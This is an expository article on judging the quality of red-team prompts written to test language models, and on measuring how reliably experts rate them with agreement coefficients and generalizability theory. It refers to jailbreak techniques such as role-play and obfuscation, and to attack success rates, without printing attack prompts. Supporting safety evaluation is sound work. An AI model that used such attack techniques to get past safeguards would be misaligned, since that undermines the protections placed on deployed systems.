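# Measuring the reliability of expert judgments about red-team prompt quality

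## What experts rate in a red-team prompt, and what reliability means

A red-team prompt is an input that a person or machine writes to test whether an AI system will behave unsafely. The system is usually a large language model or a product built on one, and unsafe behaviour ranges from helping with a crime to exposing private data. Some prompts ask directly for something the system should refuse, while others use an attack technique, such as role-play or obfuscation, to get the same request past the safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of attack techniques to 264 plain seed prompts. Across eight language models, the share of unsafe responses rose from about 11% on the plain prompts to about 19% on the attacked versions. That comparison means little if the attacked versions are garbled or don't use the techniques they are labelled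 with, so someone has to read the prompts.

Writing red-team prompts by hand is expensive and slow, and according to *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, it seldom covers several languages. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TroubleLLM*, add that the work harms the writers' mental health. They trained a language model to generate test prompts from a keyword, a topic or an attack style. Such generators can produce thousands of prompts in a language as easily as a few dozen. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), developers rarely do safety training outside English, but attackers can write in other languages. Test prompts are therefore needed in those languages too.

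Large prompt sets can be repetitive and mislabeled. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming as a form of measurement, warns that language models tend to generate typical cases and repeat a few templates, so a bank of 10,000 items may hold far less variety than its size suggests. The chapter also mentions a prompt set that labeled a request for tips on using adult dating apps as harmful. A fluent expert would catch that error in seconds, but experts are scarce because each language needs people who know both the language and the risk. The usual compromise is to have experts read a sample. Another is to use language models instead. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* received more than 42,000 attacks, checked them for validity, removed duplicates, and had language models score the rest on a 20-point rubric.

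### Realism, technique fidelity and fluency

Realism is how plausible it is that a real attacker or user would send the prompt. Most of the published scales come from work on milder prompts. In *PQR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated questions that trip up a shopping assistant and had domain experts rate, on a three-point scale, how closely each one resembled a real shopper's question. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) rates the realism of the writing style and of the situation on separate five-point scales, because people can recognise a situation from their own work and still find the wording odd. Raters in both studies know the people whose writing they have in mind, but few people have seen what attackers type, so it is less clear what a rater should compare an attack with.

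Technique fidelity is how fully a prompt carries out the attack technique it is labeled with. Xu and colleagues reduced this to a true-or-false question about whether the sentence followed the requested style. The question is quick to answer, but it does not separate a half-finished attack from a missing one.

Fluency is how far the prompt reads like the writing of a native speaker, and it is mainly a concern for translated prompts. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) had native speakers rate translations into several Indian languages from 1 to 5 on fluency, on adequacy (whether the meaning survived) and on whether the harmful intent survived. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) used two similar scales, naturalness and "fidelity" (faithfulness to the source text, not to an attack technique). How much fluency affects the final safety result is open to dispute. The Frontier Model Forum warns that translating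 English tests introduces stilted phrasing and shifts in meaning, but *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variance in its cross-language safety measure.

A prompt can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, a hypothetical Italian prompt labelled "role-play" asks an office assistant for a file that the assistant should not share. The prompt is idiomatic throughout, but its only role-play is a closing remark that the whole thing is a game. An Italian reader would rate it high for fluency and low for technique fidelity. A translated version that gives the assistant a character and keeps the scene going throughout, but uses English word order, would rate low for fluency and high for technique fidelity. Realism is harder to rate, because an attacker writing in a second language might well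 produce the clumsy version.

### A commercial example

*Strengthening multilingual AI safety guardrails with expert-validated adversarial data*, a case study by the technology services company TELUS Digital, describes this kind of review at production scale. The client was a networking and cybersecurity provider whose AI assistants can act on sensitive systems. TELUS Digital reports that its generator, Fuel iX Fortify, produced 40,000 prompts in English, French, Italian, German and Spanish, and that native-speaking red-team specialists then reviewed 2,500 of them (6.25%). It drew the sample at random, with light stratification to balance attack techniques, safety categories and languages. An even split would give about 500 prompts per language, and far fewer for each technique within a language.

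The specialists scored each sampled prompt on three points:

- **Objective alignment:** whether the prompt pursues its intended adversarial aim and sits in the right safety category.
- **Technique correctness:** whether it executes its attack technique or merely refers to it.
- **Native-language fluency:** whether it reads as a native speaker's text, free of traces of translation.

Technique correctness means the same thing as technique fidelity. The rubric has no separate item for realism, although the company says its reviewers verified realism and edited prompts to improve it.

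TELUS Digital also says that the standardized rubric, applied the same way in all five languages, reduced inter-rater variance. That may be true, but the company gives no reliability figure with or without the rubric. It also does not say how many specialists rated each prompt, and disagreement cannot be measured unless at least two people rate some of the same prompts. The company reports that scores were consistently high before and after editing, and concludes that the generator was sound on its own. Lenient raters, or a scale too coarse to pick up faults, would also produce high scores. The company also has an interest in the answer because it markets Fortify to other businesses (TELUS Digital, 2026).

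In a step that had little to do with the rubric, TELUS Digital also regenerated and replaced any prompt that the client's own guardrails classified as benign. Some of those prompts were presumably harmless, but others may have been real attacks that the guardrails failed to detect, and a tester would want to keep those.

The same difficulty arises when people use attack success rate, the share of prompts that draw an unsafe response from a given model, to measure prompt quality. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers, found that researchers often take their criteria for success from earlier datasets or classifiers without stating them, and that the choice of evaluator and cutoff can change the rate. In one comparison, that choice changed which model looked more robust. A success rate depends on the target model and the judge as well as the prompt, whereas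 an expert rates the prompt's text.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which scores would stay the same under other equally acceptable conditions, such as a different qualified rater. Scores can be reliable without being valid, that is, without measuring what they are supposed to measure.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated data in which language models mark 120 short requests by learners of English. Repeated runs of one model under one set of instructions agree almost perfectly, with an agreement coefficient between .91 and .94. The reliability of a single score falls to .74 once other models and other wordings of the instructions also count as acceptable. Kishore also built a fault into the simulated models, which gave 0.23 of a point extra for each standard deviation of length, but this did not show up in any of the reliability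 or agreement figures.

Human experts can share a fault in the same way. If every member of a panel takes a formal tone as a sign that no real person wrote the prompt, their realism scores will agree closely but be wrong, and better agreement would not reveal the error. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) includes guidelines for annotators who rank ordinary chatbot prompts by how likely a real person is to have typed them. The guidelines warn against this assumption because many real users want help with formal writing.

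Estimating reliability requires first choosing the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores are meant to tell apart. In an exam, it is the student. In a prompt review, it could be the individual prompt, the language or the generator, and the choice determines what counts as error. For example, differences between prompts in the same language are what a reviewer looks for when trying to find weak prompts, but they are noise around each language's average when the aim is to compare Italian with German.

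*An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) defines a facet as a set of similar conditions of measurement. Raters are one example, since the rater can vary during measurement. Confusingly, some authors also use "rubric facets" to mean criteria such as realism or fluency. Specialists also count facets differently. For a writing test with students, essay topics and raters, Brennan counts two facets because he leaves out the object of measurement, the students. Researchers in the many-facet Rasch tradition, which goes back to Linacre, count all three, as *The Analysis of Rater Effects* explains.

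### Severity and rank order

Two raters can differ in ways that have very different consequences. The fluency marks below, out of 5, are invented.

| | Case 1: rater A | Case 1: rater B | Case 2: rater A | Case 2: rater B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Prompt 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Prompt 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

In case 1, rater B marks every prompt one point lower than rater A, but both rank the prompts in the same order. Adding a point to each of B's marks removes the disagreement. In case 2, the raters are equally severe on average but rank the prompts in opposite orders. No adjustment will reconcile them, and averaging their marks gives every prompt a 4, which doesn't help decide which one to keep. Counting identical marks would be misleading here, since case 1 has none and case 2 has one.

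The repair in case 1 is possible only because both raters read the same prompts. Raters are crossed with prompts when every rater scores every prompt. They are nested in languages when each rater scores prompts in only one language. Multilingual work tends to be nested because few people are native speakers of five languages. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), each native speaker reviewed all 440 prompts in a single language. Suppose rater A in case 1 had read only Italian prompts and rater B only German ones. The German prompts would score a point lower, and you could not tell from the marks whether they were worse or rater B was stricter. TELUS Digital does not say whether any of its specialists scored more than one language.

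The design also affects the reliability figure. In Brennan's hypothetical writing test, the same underlying estimates give a coefficient of .74 when the same two raters mark every essay topic and .76 when each topic has its own pair. The coefficient is .88 if conclusions are limited to those particular topics. Brennan concludes that quoting a procedure's reliability without explaining how it was obtained can be very misleading.

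### What depends on the ratings

The most immediate decision is whether to discard a prompt. Maple and colleagues exclude attack prompts with invalid or incomplete transformations and replace them with prompts from a different attack in the same category. This decision depends on the actual mark as well as the order, so a severe rater may discard prompts that a lenient one would keep. If prompts marked below 4 are discarded, rater A in case 1 discards one prompt and rater B discards two. In case 2, each rater discards a different prompt.

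Mistakes on individual prompts matter less when deciding whether to accept a whole dataset, because they largely cancel out over 2,500 prompts. But if the specialists are all too lenient by half a point, the average will be half a point too high, and rating another 2,500 prompts won't correct it.

The nesting problem affects comparisons between languages. *IndicSafeEval* averages native speakers' fluency ratings and reports the highest average for Punjabi and a slightly lower one for Hindi. Such a small gap could come from differences between the translations or between the raters.

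Comparisons between prompt generators are safer when the same raters score every generator's output, because a severe rater then lowers all the averages alike. Some differences are also too large to attribute to the raters. In Lu and colleagues' study, experts' average realism scores out of 3 were 2.69 for real shoppers' questions, 2.50 for the study's own generator, and 1.51 for an established method for finding jailbreaks. The naturalness scores in Xu and colleagues' study are much closer, at 4.60 out of 5 for their generator and 4.63 for a rival prompt set. If all three annotators scored all 100 prompts sampled from each source, changing nine of one source's 300 scores by one point would close that gap. Xu and colleagues cite a "consensus" on about 92% of the evaluation as evidence that the ratings are reliable, but they do not define the word, and they report that scores for the same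 item differed by as much as three points.

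## The case for agreement coefficients

The usual alternative to an undefined "consensus" is an agreement coefficient, a single number for how closely raters' scores match on the same items. Only some of the items need a second rater. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) describes the routine in which everyone annotates a shared set, the team calculates agreement, and each person then works alone on a separate portion to save time and money. Low agreement on the shared set can reveal an unclear rubric before anyone has rated the rest.

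For some decisions, a coefficient is also enough. Suppose a team has only Italian prompts, asks whether each one carries out its labelled attack technique, and discards those that don't. The team mainly needs to know whether another qualified Italian reader would discard the same prompts. With one language and one criterion, it has no language or criterion effects to separate. A rater's severity matters only when it changes a verdict, and the coefficient reflects those changes. A more elaborate analysis would probably lead to the same next step, rewriting the rubric or retraining a rater.

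Readers also know these coefficients, so a team can report one in a sentence. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, says kappa is popular partly because statistical packages offered few alternatives, so researchers kept using it despite its well-known weaknesses.

### How the coefficients work

Percent agreement is the share of items to which raters give the same score. According to *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), almost all experts consider percent agreement the most flawed measure of reliability because it counts matches that arise by chance, but they disagree about how to estimate the share of such matches.

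Cohen's kappa is the best-known correction for two raters. If A is the observed share of matches and C is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

For pass/fail verdicts, the agreement expected by chance is C = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of prompts that each rater passes. For example, two raters who each pass 80% of prompts would match on 68% by chance (0.64 + 0.04). If they actually match on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less.

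Agreement coefficients come in several variants. Scott's pi pools the two raters' pass rates before calculating chance agreement, and Fleiss' kappa extends that idea to more than two raters. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on ordered scales, so ratings of 4 and 5 count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

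With Krippendorff's alpha, the analyst chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. With squared differences, a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Alpha can be calculated for any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing, which is convenient when experts skip prompts. Menzner and Leidner show that for complete yes/no data, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small-sample correction.

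The intraclass correlation (ICC) is meant for numerical scores. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data, defines it as the proportion of variance in ratings that comes from true differences between items. Let P be the variance between prompts, R the variance between raters' average levels (their severity), and E everything left over, including disagreements about particular prompts. When every rater scores every prompt, the main forms are:

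| | One rater's score | Average of k raters |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | P / (P + E) | P / (P + E/k) |
| Absolute agreement | P / (P + R + E) | P / (P + (R + E)/k) |

The consistency form ignores differences in rater severity, which suits a team that only wants to rank prompts, while a team with a fixed cutoff needs the absolute-agreement form, which counts those differences as error. Averaging ratings raises either coefficient because raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. A team that collects three ratings but keeps only one per prompt should therefore report the single-rater form. If each prompt has a different set of raters, the team can use a one-way form, but it cannot separate rater severity (R) from residual error (E).

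### Two checks of model responses

Recent red-teaming papers use these measures mostly to check labels on model responses. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 330 responses to jailbreak attacks, each labelled by whether it fully answered the original malicious question. Three annotators independently labelled 100 of them, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86. The account of this check does not specify the annotators' expertise. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect", but *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out that they acknowledged its boundaries were arbitrary.

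This is a strong result, partly because the test set left out explicit refusals, which would have been easy to agree on. The accuracy figures in the paper imply that 73 of the 330 responses counted as successes. If the sample of 100 had the same mix, a kappa of 0.86 would correspond to about 95% agreement between pairs of annotators, compared with about 66% by chance. The agreement shows that three people applied the criterion alike. The paper also says it confirms that the criterion is objective, but James warns that biased or oversimplified guidelines can also produce high agreement.

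In *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two domain experts labelled 700 of 32,491 jailbreak cases and agreed on 93.43% of those they labelled. The large sample makes that percentage precise, but the comparison includes no figure corrected for chance agreement. If the labels were yes or no and both experts said yes equally often, 93.43% agreement would give a kappa of 0.87 if half the cases were successes and about 0.64 if a tenth were. The second mix may be closer to the actual one, since most attacks in the benchmark scored low.

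Neither study asked anyone to rate a prompt. Judging whether a response answers a question is a narrower task than judging whether a real attacker would have written the question, so a panel rating realism may not be able to reach these figures.

### The skew problem

Because kappa depends on the mix of verdicts, it can be low when nearly every prompt is good, even if raters usually agree. In an invented example, two raters pass or fail the prompts in two batches of 100. They disagree on 10 prompts in each batch, with each rater failing five that the other passes. In the skewed batch, they agree on 90 passes and no fails. Each rater passes 95 prompts, so chance agreement is 90.5%, slightly above the observed 90%, and kappa is about −0.05. In the balanced batch, they agree on 45 passes and 45 fails, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80.

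On rating scales, too, annotators can agree often and still have a low agreement coefficient. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored legal summaries for form. They gave identical marks 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, but their weighted kappa was −0.11.

Many researchers call this the kappa paradox, but the low kappa reflects a real problem. In the skewed batch, the two raters disagreed on 10 prompts and never failed the same one. Nothing in their verdicts suggests that they can recognise a bad prompt. If the review is meant to find bad prompts, that matters more than the 90 prompts they both passed.

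### An expert check of prompts

Skew affects the closest published parallel to a prompt-quality review. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes MSafeTemp, a large multilingual set of harmful prompts and benign counterparts that language models generated from templates. Unpaid volunteers with professional experience in areas such as AI safety, red-teaming or content moderation rated prompts in a language they spoke natively or fluently. Each volunteer received 40 prompts, half labelled harmful and half benign, and saw no model responses. They rated naturalness, which is close to fluency, and cultural fit from 1 to 5, and said whether the safety label was correct. The form had no question about technique fidelity or about whether a real attacker would send the prompt.

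Fifteen volunteers made 600 judgments of 440 prompts in 11 languages. Naturalness averaged 4.43 out of 5, and only about 5% of the ratings were 1 or 2. The volunteers endorsed 91% of the harmful labels. Of the benign labels, they endorsed only 65%, rejected 19%, and skipped or were unsure about the rest. Some thought a fictional or softened scenario still had harmful intent. As Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge, the disputes therefore reflect both faulty prompts and different readings of the rubric.

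Only four of the languages had two raters, so agreement could be calculated only for those. On the safety labels, the results were:

| Language | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| English | 39 of 40 | 0.000 |
| German | 39 of 40 | 0.000 |
| Bulgarian | 31 of 40 | 0.377 |
| Ukrainian | 27 of 40 | 0.000 |

Kappa is zero for English, German and Ukrainian because, according to the published counts, one of the two raters in each language endorsed all 40 labels. When one rater never varies, observed agreement always equals chance agreement, so kappa is zero whether the pair differs on one label or 13. Anyone who saw only the kappas would conclude that Bulgarian had the best agreement and that English was no better than Ukrainian.

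The samples are also small. For Bulgarian, 31 matches out of 40 is compatible with a long-run agreement rate from about 62% to 88%. The study gives no agreement figure for naturalness, so it is unclear how much the 4.43 depends on who volunteered. Neuwinger and colleagues call their pooled figures descriptive and say broader claims about quality need more independent raters.

### Adjusting for skew

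Defenders of agreement coefficients answer the skew problem by changing the estimate of chance agreement. The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement at 50% for yes/no verdicts. Gwet's AC1 sets it at 2p(1 − p), where p is the pooled pass rate, so chance agreement shrinks as verdicts become more lopsided. A weighted version, AC2, handles rating scales. For MSafeTemp's label check, AC1 calculated from the published counts is about 0.97 for English and German, 0.74 for Bulgarian and 0.64 for Ukrainian, which ranks the languages in the same order as raw agreement.

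Researchers often use AC1 when most items pass. *AnyGroundBench* (2026) reports an AC1 of 0.879 and 91% agreement for quality-control decisions on video annotations, most of which were "acceptable". *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports percent agreement, kappa and AC1.

*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) notes that PABAK depends only on observed agreement. For yes/no verdicts, it equals twice the percent agreement minus one, so it adds no information beyond percent agreement. Menzner and Leidner raise the more serious objection that PABAK and AC1 can both be positive when raters' verdicts are independent. The table below compares the two invented batches with the result expected from two raters who each pass 95% of prompts at random.

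| | Skewed batch | Balanced batch | Random raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The random raters score slightly higher on AC1 than the real raters in either batch. The usual verbal labels make this problem worse. *AnyGroundBench* describes its AC1 values as "substantial to near-perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. However, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says that this scale is inappropriate for AC1, whose values are not comparable with kappa's.

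The choice between kappa and AC1 depends on why nearly every prompt passes. If the generator is good, two careful raters will pass 95% of its prompts, and kappa will count most of their correct verdicts as chance agreement. But lenient raters might pass 95% of any set of prompts, and they would still get a high AC1. The verdicts alone don't show which explanation is true. One way to find out is to include prompts with known faults, such as a "role-play" attack that contains no role-play, and count how many each rater catches.

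Without such a test, it helps to report agreement on passes and fails separately. Agreement on fails is twice the number of prompts that both raters failed, divided by the total number of fails they gave. It is 0% in the skewed batch and 90% in the balanced one. Menzner and Leidner recommend looking at both figures. They also advise researchers to choose their main coefficient in advance, so they can't later pick whichever one looks best.

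### What a single coefficient hides

A coefficient that handles skew well still reduces every kind of disagreement to one number. The two cases of invented fluency marks in the previous section show why this is a problem.

| | Case 1: severity differs | Case 2: order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | 33% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.29 | 0 |
| Weighted kappa (squared differences) | 0.57 | −1 |
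| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.55 | −0.67 |
| ICC, consistency, one rater | 1 | −1 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, one rater | 0.67 | below 0 |

Percent agreement and unweighted kappa both rate case 2 higher, although a simple adjustment can fix the disagreement only in case 1. The other measures correctly rate case 1 higher. A negative ICC means that the scores do not separate the prompts; the estimate can fall below zero even though a share of variance can't. But a weighted kappa of 0.57 on its own could come from a severe rater or from two raters who disagree moderately about which prompts are best.

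Defenders can answer that teams don't have to rely on one coefficient. In case 1, the two ICC forms give 1 and 0.67, and the difference is due entirely to severity. A team that reports both forms, or just compares the raters' averages, will find the strict rater with almost no extra work. This is a good answer when there is only one language and one criterion.

An ICC also depends on which prompts the team samples. If half the prompts in a batch deserve a 4 for fluency and half deserve a 5, P is 0.25. If E is also 0.25 and the raters are equally severe, the single-rater ICC is 0.50. If the team instead picks prompts evenly from all five score levels, P rises to 2 and the ICC rises to 0.89, although the raters' errors are the same size. That sample is reasonable for testing whether raters can tell bad prompts from good ones, but the 0.89 does not describe their reliability on the original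 batch. A narrow spread has the opposite effect, as in *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), where the same ratings gave an average alpha of 0.157 and an AC2 of 0.764.

A remaining objection is that one pooled coefficient hides differences between languages and criteria. A team could calculate a separate coefficient for each combination, which would mean 15 for five languages and three criteria. These would show where raters agree least, which might be all that someone revising the rubric needs. But a lower ICC for German than for Italian could mean that the German raters are less careful or that the German prompts are more alike. And when each language has its own raters, all 15 coefficients could be 1 even if one panel marked a full point lower than another.

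## The case for generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is an alternative to calculating 15 separate coefficients. An analyst estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from prompts, raters and other sources, then uses the estimates to predict how reliable a review with different staffing would be.

Generalizability theory treats a rating as a sample. When an Italian specialist gives a prompt a 4 for fluency, the team would usually have been just as happy with a rating from another qualified specialist, or from the same one a week later. Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963), in *Theory of Generalizability*, recast reliability as how well one can generalize from a single observation to the universe of observations it came from. Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, point out that the work behind the theory was done mainly in the 1960s, though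 many researchers date it from a 1972 monograph that the three wrote with Harinder Nanda. Kishore and other recent researchers draw on Robert Brennan's 2001 book, *Generalizability Theory*.

The team decides which observations belong to the universe. In the 1992 module, Brennan imagines one investigator who accepts only college instructors with a doctorate in English as essay raters and another who wants high school teachers. Neither is wrong, but results from one group of raters may not hold for the other. A team reviewing prompts could likewise accept any native speaker with red-teaming experience, or only people who have attacked AI assistants like the client's. A prompt's universe score is the average rating it would get from all the acceptable raters. The older term "true score" suggests there is only one such number, but a prompt could have one universe score for realism among security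 specialists and another among ordinary users.

### The model for one language and one criterion

In the simplest design, several raters each score the same prompts once, in one language and on one criterion. The score that rater r gives prompt p is

X(pr) = μ + ν(p) + ν(r) + ν(pr,e).

μ is the average over all prompts and raters, ν(p) is how far the prompt's universe score lies above or below that average, and ν(r) is how lenient or strict the rater is. The last term is the remainder. Suppose the overall average is 3.8, the prompt is 0.5 points better than average, and the rater is 0.3 points stricter than average. The model predicts a rating of 3.8 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 4.0. If the rater gives a 3, the remainder is −1.0.

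The variance of each term is a variance component, and the components add up to the total variance of single ratings:

σ²(X) = σ²(p) + σ²(r) + σ²(pr,e).

These are the quantities P, R and E from the intraclass correlation (ICC) formulas. The prompt component, σ²(p), is the variance of the prompts' universe scores, and the rater component, σ²(r), is the variance in raters' severity. The residual component, σ²(pr,e), combines raters' differing opinions about particular prompts (the prompt-by-rater interaction) with noise such as slips of attention. For this design, the theory adds little to a well-chosen ICC. It is more useful when the analyst plans a new review or adds another source of variation.

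### Estimating the components

Analysts traditionally get the components from three mean squares, which come from the analysis of variance. The mean square for prompts, MS(p), is the variance of the prompts' average scores multiplied by the number of raters, n(r). The mean square for raters, MS(r), is the variance of the raters' averages multiplied by the number of prompts, n(p). For the residual mean square, MS(pr), the analyst subtracts the prompt and rater effects from every score, squares what is left, adds up the squares and divides by (n(p) − 1)(n(r) − 1). Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, gives their expected values:

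- MS(p) = σ²(pr,e) + n(r) σ²(p)
- MS(r) = σ²(pr,e) + n(p) σ²(r)
- MS(pr) = σ²(pr,e)

The residual component appears in all three lines because averages differ by luck even when prompts are equally good and raters equally severe. Subtracting it leaves the real differences:

- σ²(p) = [MS(p) − MS(pr)] / n(r)
- σ²(r) = [MS(r) − MS(pr)] / n(p)

The two earlier cases of invented fluency marks show the arithmetic. In case 1, where rater B marks every prompt one point lower than rater A, the mean squares are 2 for prompts, 1.5 for raters and 0 for the residual. The prompt component is 2/2 = 1, the rater component is 1.5/3 = 0.5, and the residual component is 0, so all the disagreement is due to a difference in severity. In case 2, where the raters rank the prompts in opposite orders, the mean squares are 0, 0 and 2. The residual component is 2, but the prompt component is (0 − 2)/2 = −1, which is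 impossible because a variance cannot be negative.

### Negative estimates and missing ratings

Case 2 is extreme, but negative estimates are common in small studies. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, attribute them to sampling error or a model that does not suit the data, and cite simulations that produced many negative estimates when a facet had only about five levels. Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but they differ over when to do it. The 1972 monograph suggests using the zero in later calculations. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) keeps the negative values until every other component has been calculated, and replaces them with zero only in the published results. The choice rarely matters much. In a study with three raters and several criteria, it would change the prompt component by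 0.01 if the prompt-by-rater estimate were −0.03. Shavelson and Webb note that the corrected estimates are biased either way.

The formulas above assume that every rater scored every prompt, but experts skip prompts and some leave halfway through. When ratings are missing, there is no longer a single way to divide the total variation into sums of squares, and the analyst has to choose between several methods. Most analysts now avoid the problem by using restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the variances that make the available ratings most probable, with an allowance for having estimated the overall average from the same data. With complete data and no negative estimates, REML and the mean squares give the same answer.

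A Bayesian analyst instead starts with a prior distribution, which states how plausible each variance is before anyone sees the ratings, and updates it with the data. The prior rules out negative variances. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, another chapter of the textbook mentioned earlier, stresses that a full Bayesian analysis reports the whole range of variances that remain plausible given the data. This is useful with three or four raters, although the choice of prior then strongly influences the rater component, so the team should report which prior it used.

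### Choosing the number of raters

Generalizability theory divides the work into two studies. In the G-study (generalizability study), the analyst estimates the variance components for single ratings. In the D-study (decision study), the analyst uses them to calculate how reliable the average rating would be with any number of raters. The D-study usually needs no new data.

In an invented G-study, three raters score 100 Italian prompts for fluency. The mean squares are 1.70 for prompts, 10.50 for raters and 0.50 for the residual. The components are therefore

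- prompts: (1.70 − 0.50) / 3 = 0.40
- raters: (10.50 − 0.50) / 100 = 0.10
- interaction plus residual: 0.50

Averaging over n raters leaves the prompt component alone, because a prompt's universe score does not depend on how many people read it. It divides the other two by n. When the same raters read every prompt and the team only wants a ranking, severity again drops out. The relative error variance is then 0.50/n, and the generalizability coefficient is

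Eρ² = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.50/n).

With a fixed cutoff, severity counts too. The absolute error variance is (0.10 + 0.50)/n, and the dependability coefficient is

Φ = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60/n).

| Raters | Relative error variance | Absolute error variance | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

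Going from one rater to three raises the generalizability coefficient by 0.26, while going from three to five adds only 0.09. Reaching 0.90 would take 12 raters. Brennan calculates that in a design like this, raising a coefficient from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more observations, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more.

Besides fixed cutoffs, Kishore recommends the dependability coefficient for comparisons with averages from other studies, where the raters or their instructions may have differed. It also applies to rankings when each prompt has its own set of raters, a common way to divide the work. Some prompts then get stricter raters than others, which affects their order. With three raters per prompt, this lowers the coefficient for ranking from 0.71 to 0.67.

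### When every prompt is good

Now suppose the generator improves until nearly all its Italian prompts read equally well. Cut the prompt component from 0.40 to 0.05 and keep the two error components as they were. With three raters, the generalizability coefficient falls from 0.71 to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50/3) = 0.23,

and dependability falls from 0.67 to 0.20. It would take 40 raters to bring the generalizability coefficient up to 0.80.

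The coefficient is only 0.23 because it compares the size of the errors with the differences between prompts, and those differences have almost disappeared. The raters are no less careful than before. Their standard error, which is the square root of the error variance, is still 0.41 of a point for ranking and 0.45 for absolute scores, so the low coefficient is not a reason to retrain them. It does mean that a team can't trust three raters to pick the ten most fluent prompts from this batch.

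Errors can also grow while the real differences stay about the same. Brennan reanalyses a study by Llabre and colleagues in which 40 people had their blood pressure taken three times in each of several places. People's systolic pressures varied by similar amounts in the laboratory and at home, with variances of 125 and 144. But the dependability of one reading was .84 in the laboratory and only .38 at home, because the standard error was 4.8 millimetres of mercury in the laboratory and 15.3 at home. The coefficient can fall because errors grow or because real differences shrink, and the standard error shows which has happened.

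The standard error is therefore better to report when prompts are much alike, or when the team wants to know how far off one prompt's score might be. It is also in the units of the rating scale. In the invented study, a prompt that averages 4.0 from three raters has a universe score between about 3.55 and 4.45, with roughly 68% confidence. Whether that is precise enough depends on how the score will be used. Brennan quotes Michael Kane's point that an error of an ounce is harmless on a bathroom scale but unacceptable when weighing tissue samples in a laboratory. Similarly, if the cutoff is 3, an error of half a point wouldn't change the decision about a prompt that averages 4.4, but it easily could for one that averages 3.2.

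Brennan and Kane also devised a dependability coefficient for a particular cutoff, λ:

Φ(λ) = [σ²(p) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(p) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)],

where σ²(Δ) is the absolute error variance. If the uniformly good batch averages 4.4 and the cutoff is 3, Φ(λ) with three raters is 0.91. That sounds much better than 0.20, and it correctly reflects that few of these prompts are near the cutoff. But it would still be 0.91 if the prompt component were zero and the raters could not tell one prompt from another. Like AC1, it is high whenever nearly everything passes, so it can't show that the raters would notice a bad prompt.

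Keeping the errors constant was a simplification. On a five-point scale, raters have little room to disagree about prompts that most of them give a 5, so the standard error in a very good batch would probably be somewhat smaller. An overall standard error can also be too large for excellent prompts and too small for middling ones, which are most likely to fall near a cutoff.

### Rating some prompts twice

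The residual component of 0.50 still contains both stable differences of opinion and noise. If a rater gives a prompt a 2 where the model predicts a 4, the rater may dislike that kind of prompt or may have misread it. It is impossible to tell which from one score, but if the rater gives the prompt a 2 again a few weeks later, a difference of opinion is more likely.

Having raters score some of the prompts twice separates the interaction from the noise. If nothing shifts between sessions, half the average squared difference between a rater's first and second scores estimates the noise variance. For example, if the three Italian raters rescore 30 prompts each and the average squared difference is 0.40, the noise variance is 0.20, which leaves 0.30 for the interaction. The second session should come late enough for raters to have forgotten their first scores, and the prompts should be in a new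 order.

The split between interaction and noise matters most when there are few raters. In both columns below, the two add up to an invented total of 0.50, and the prompt component is still 0.40.

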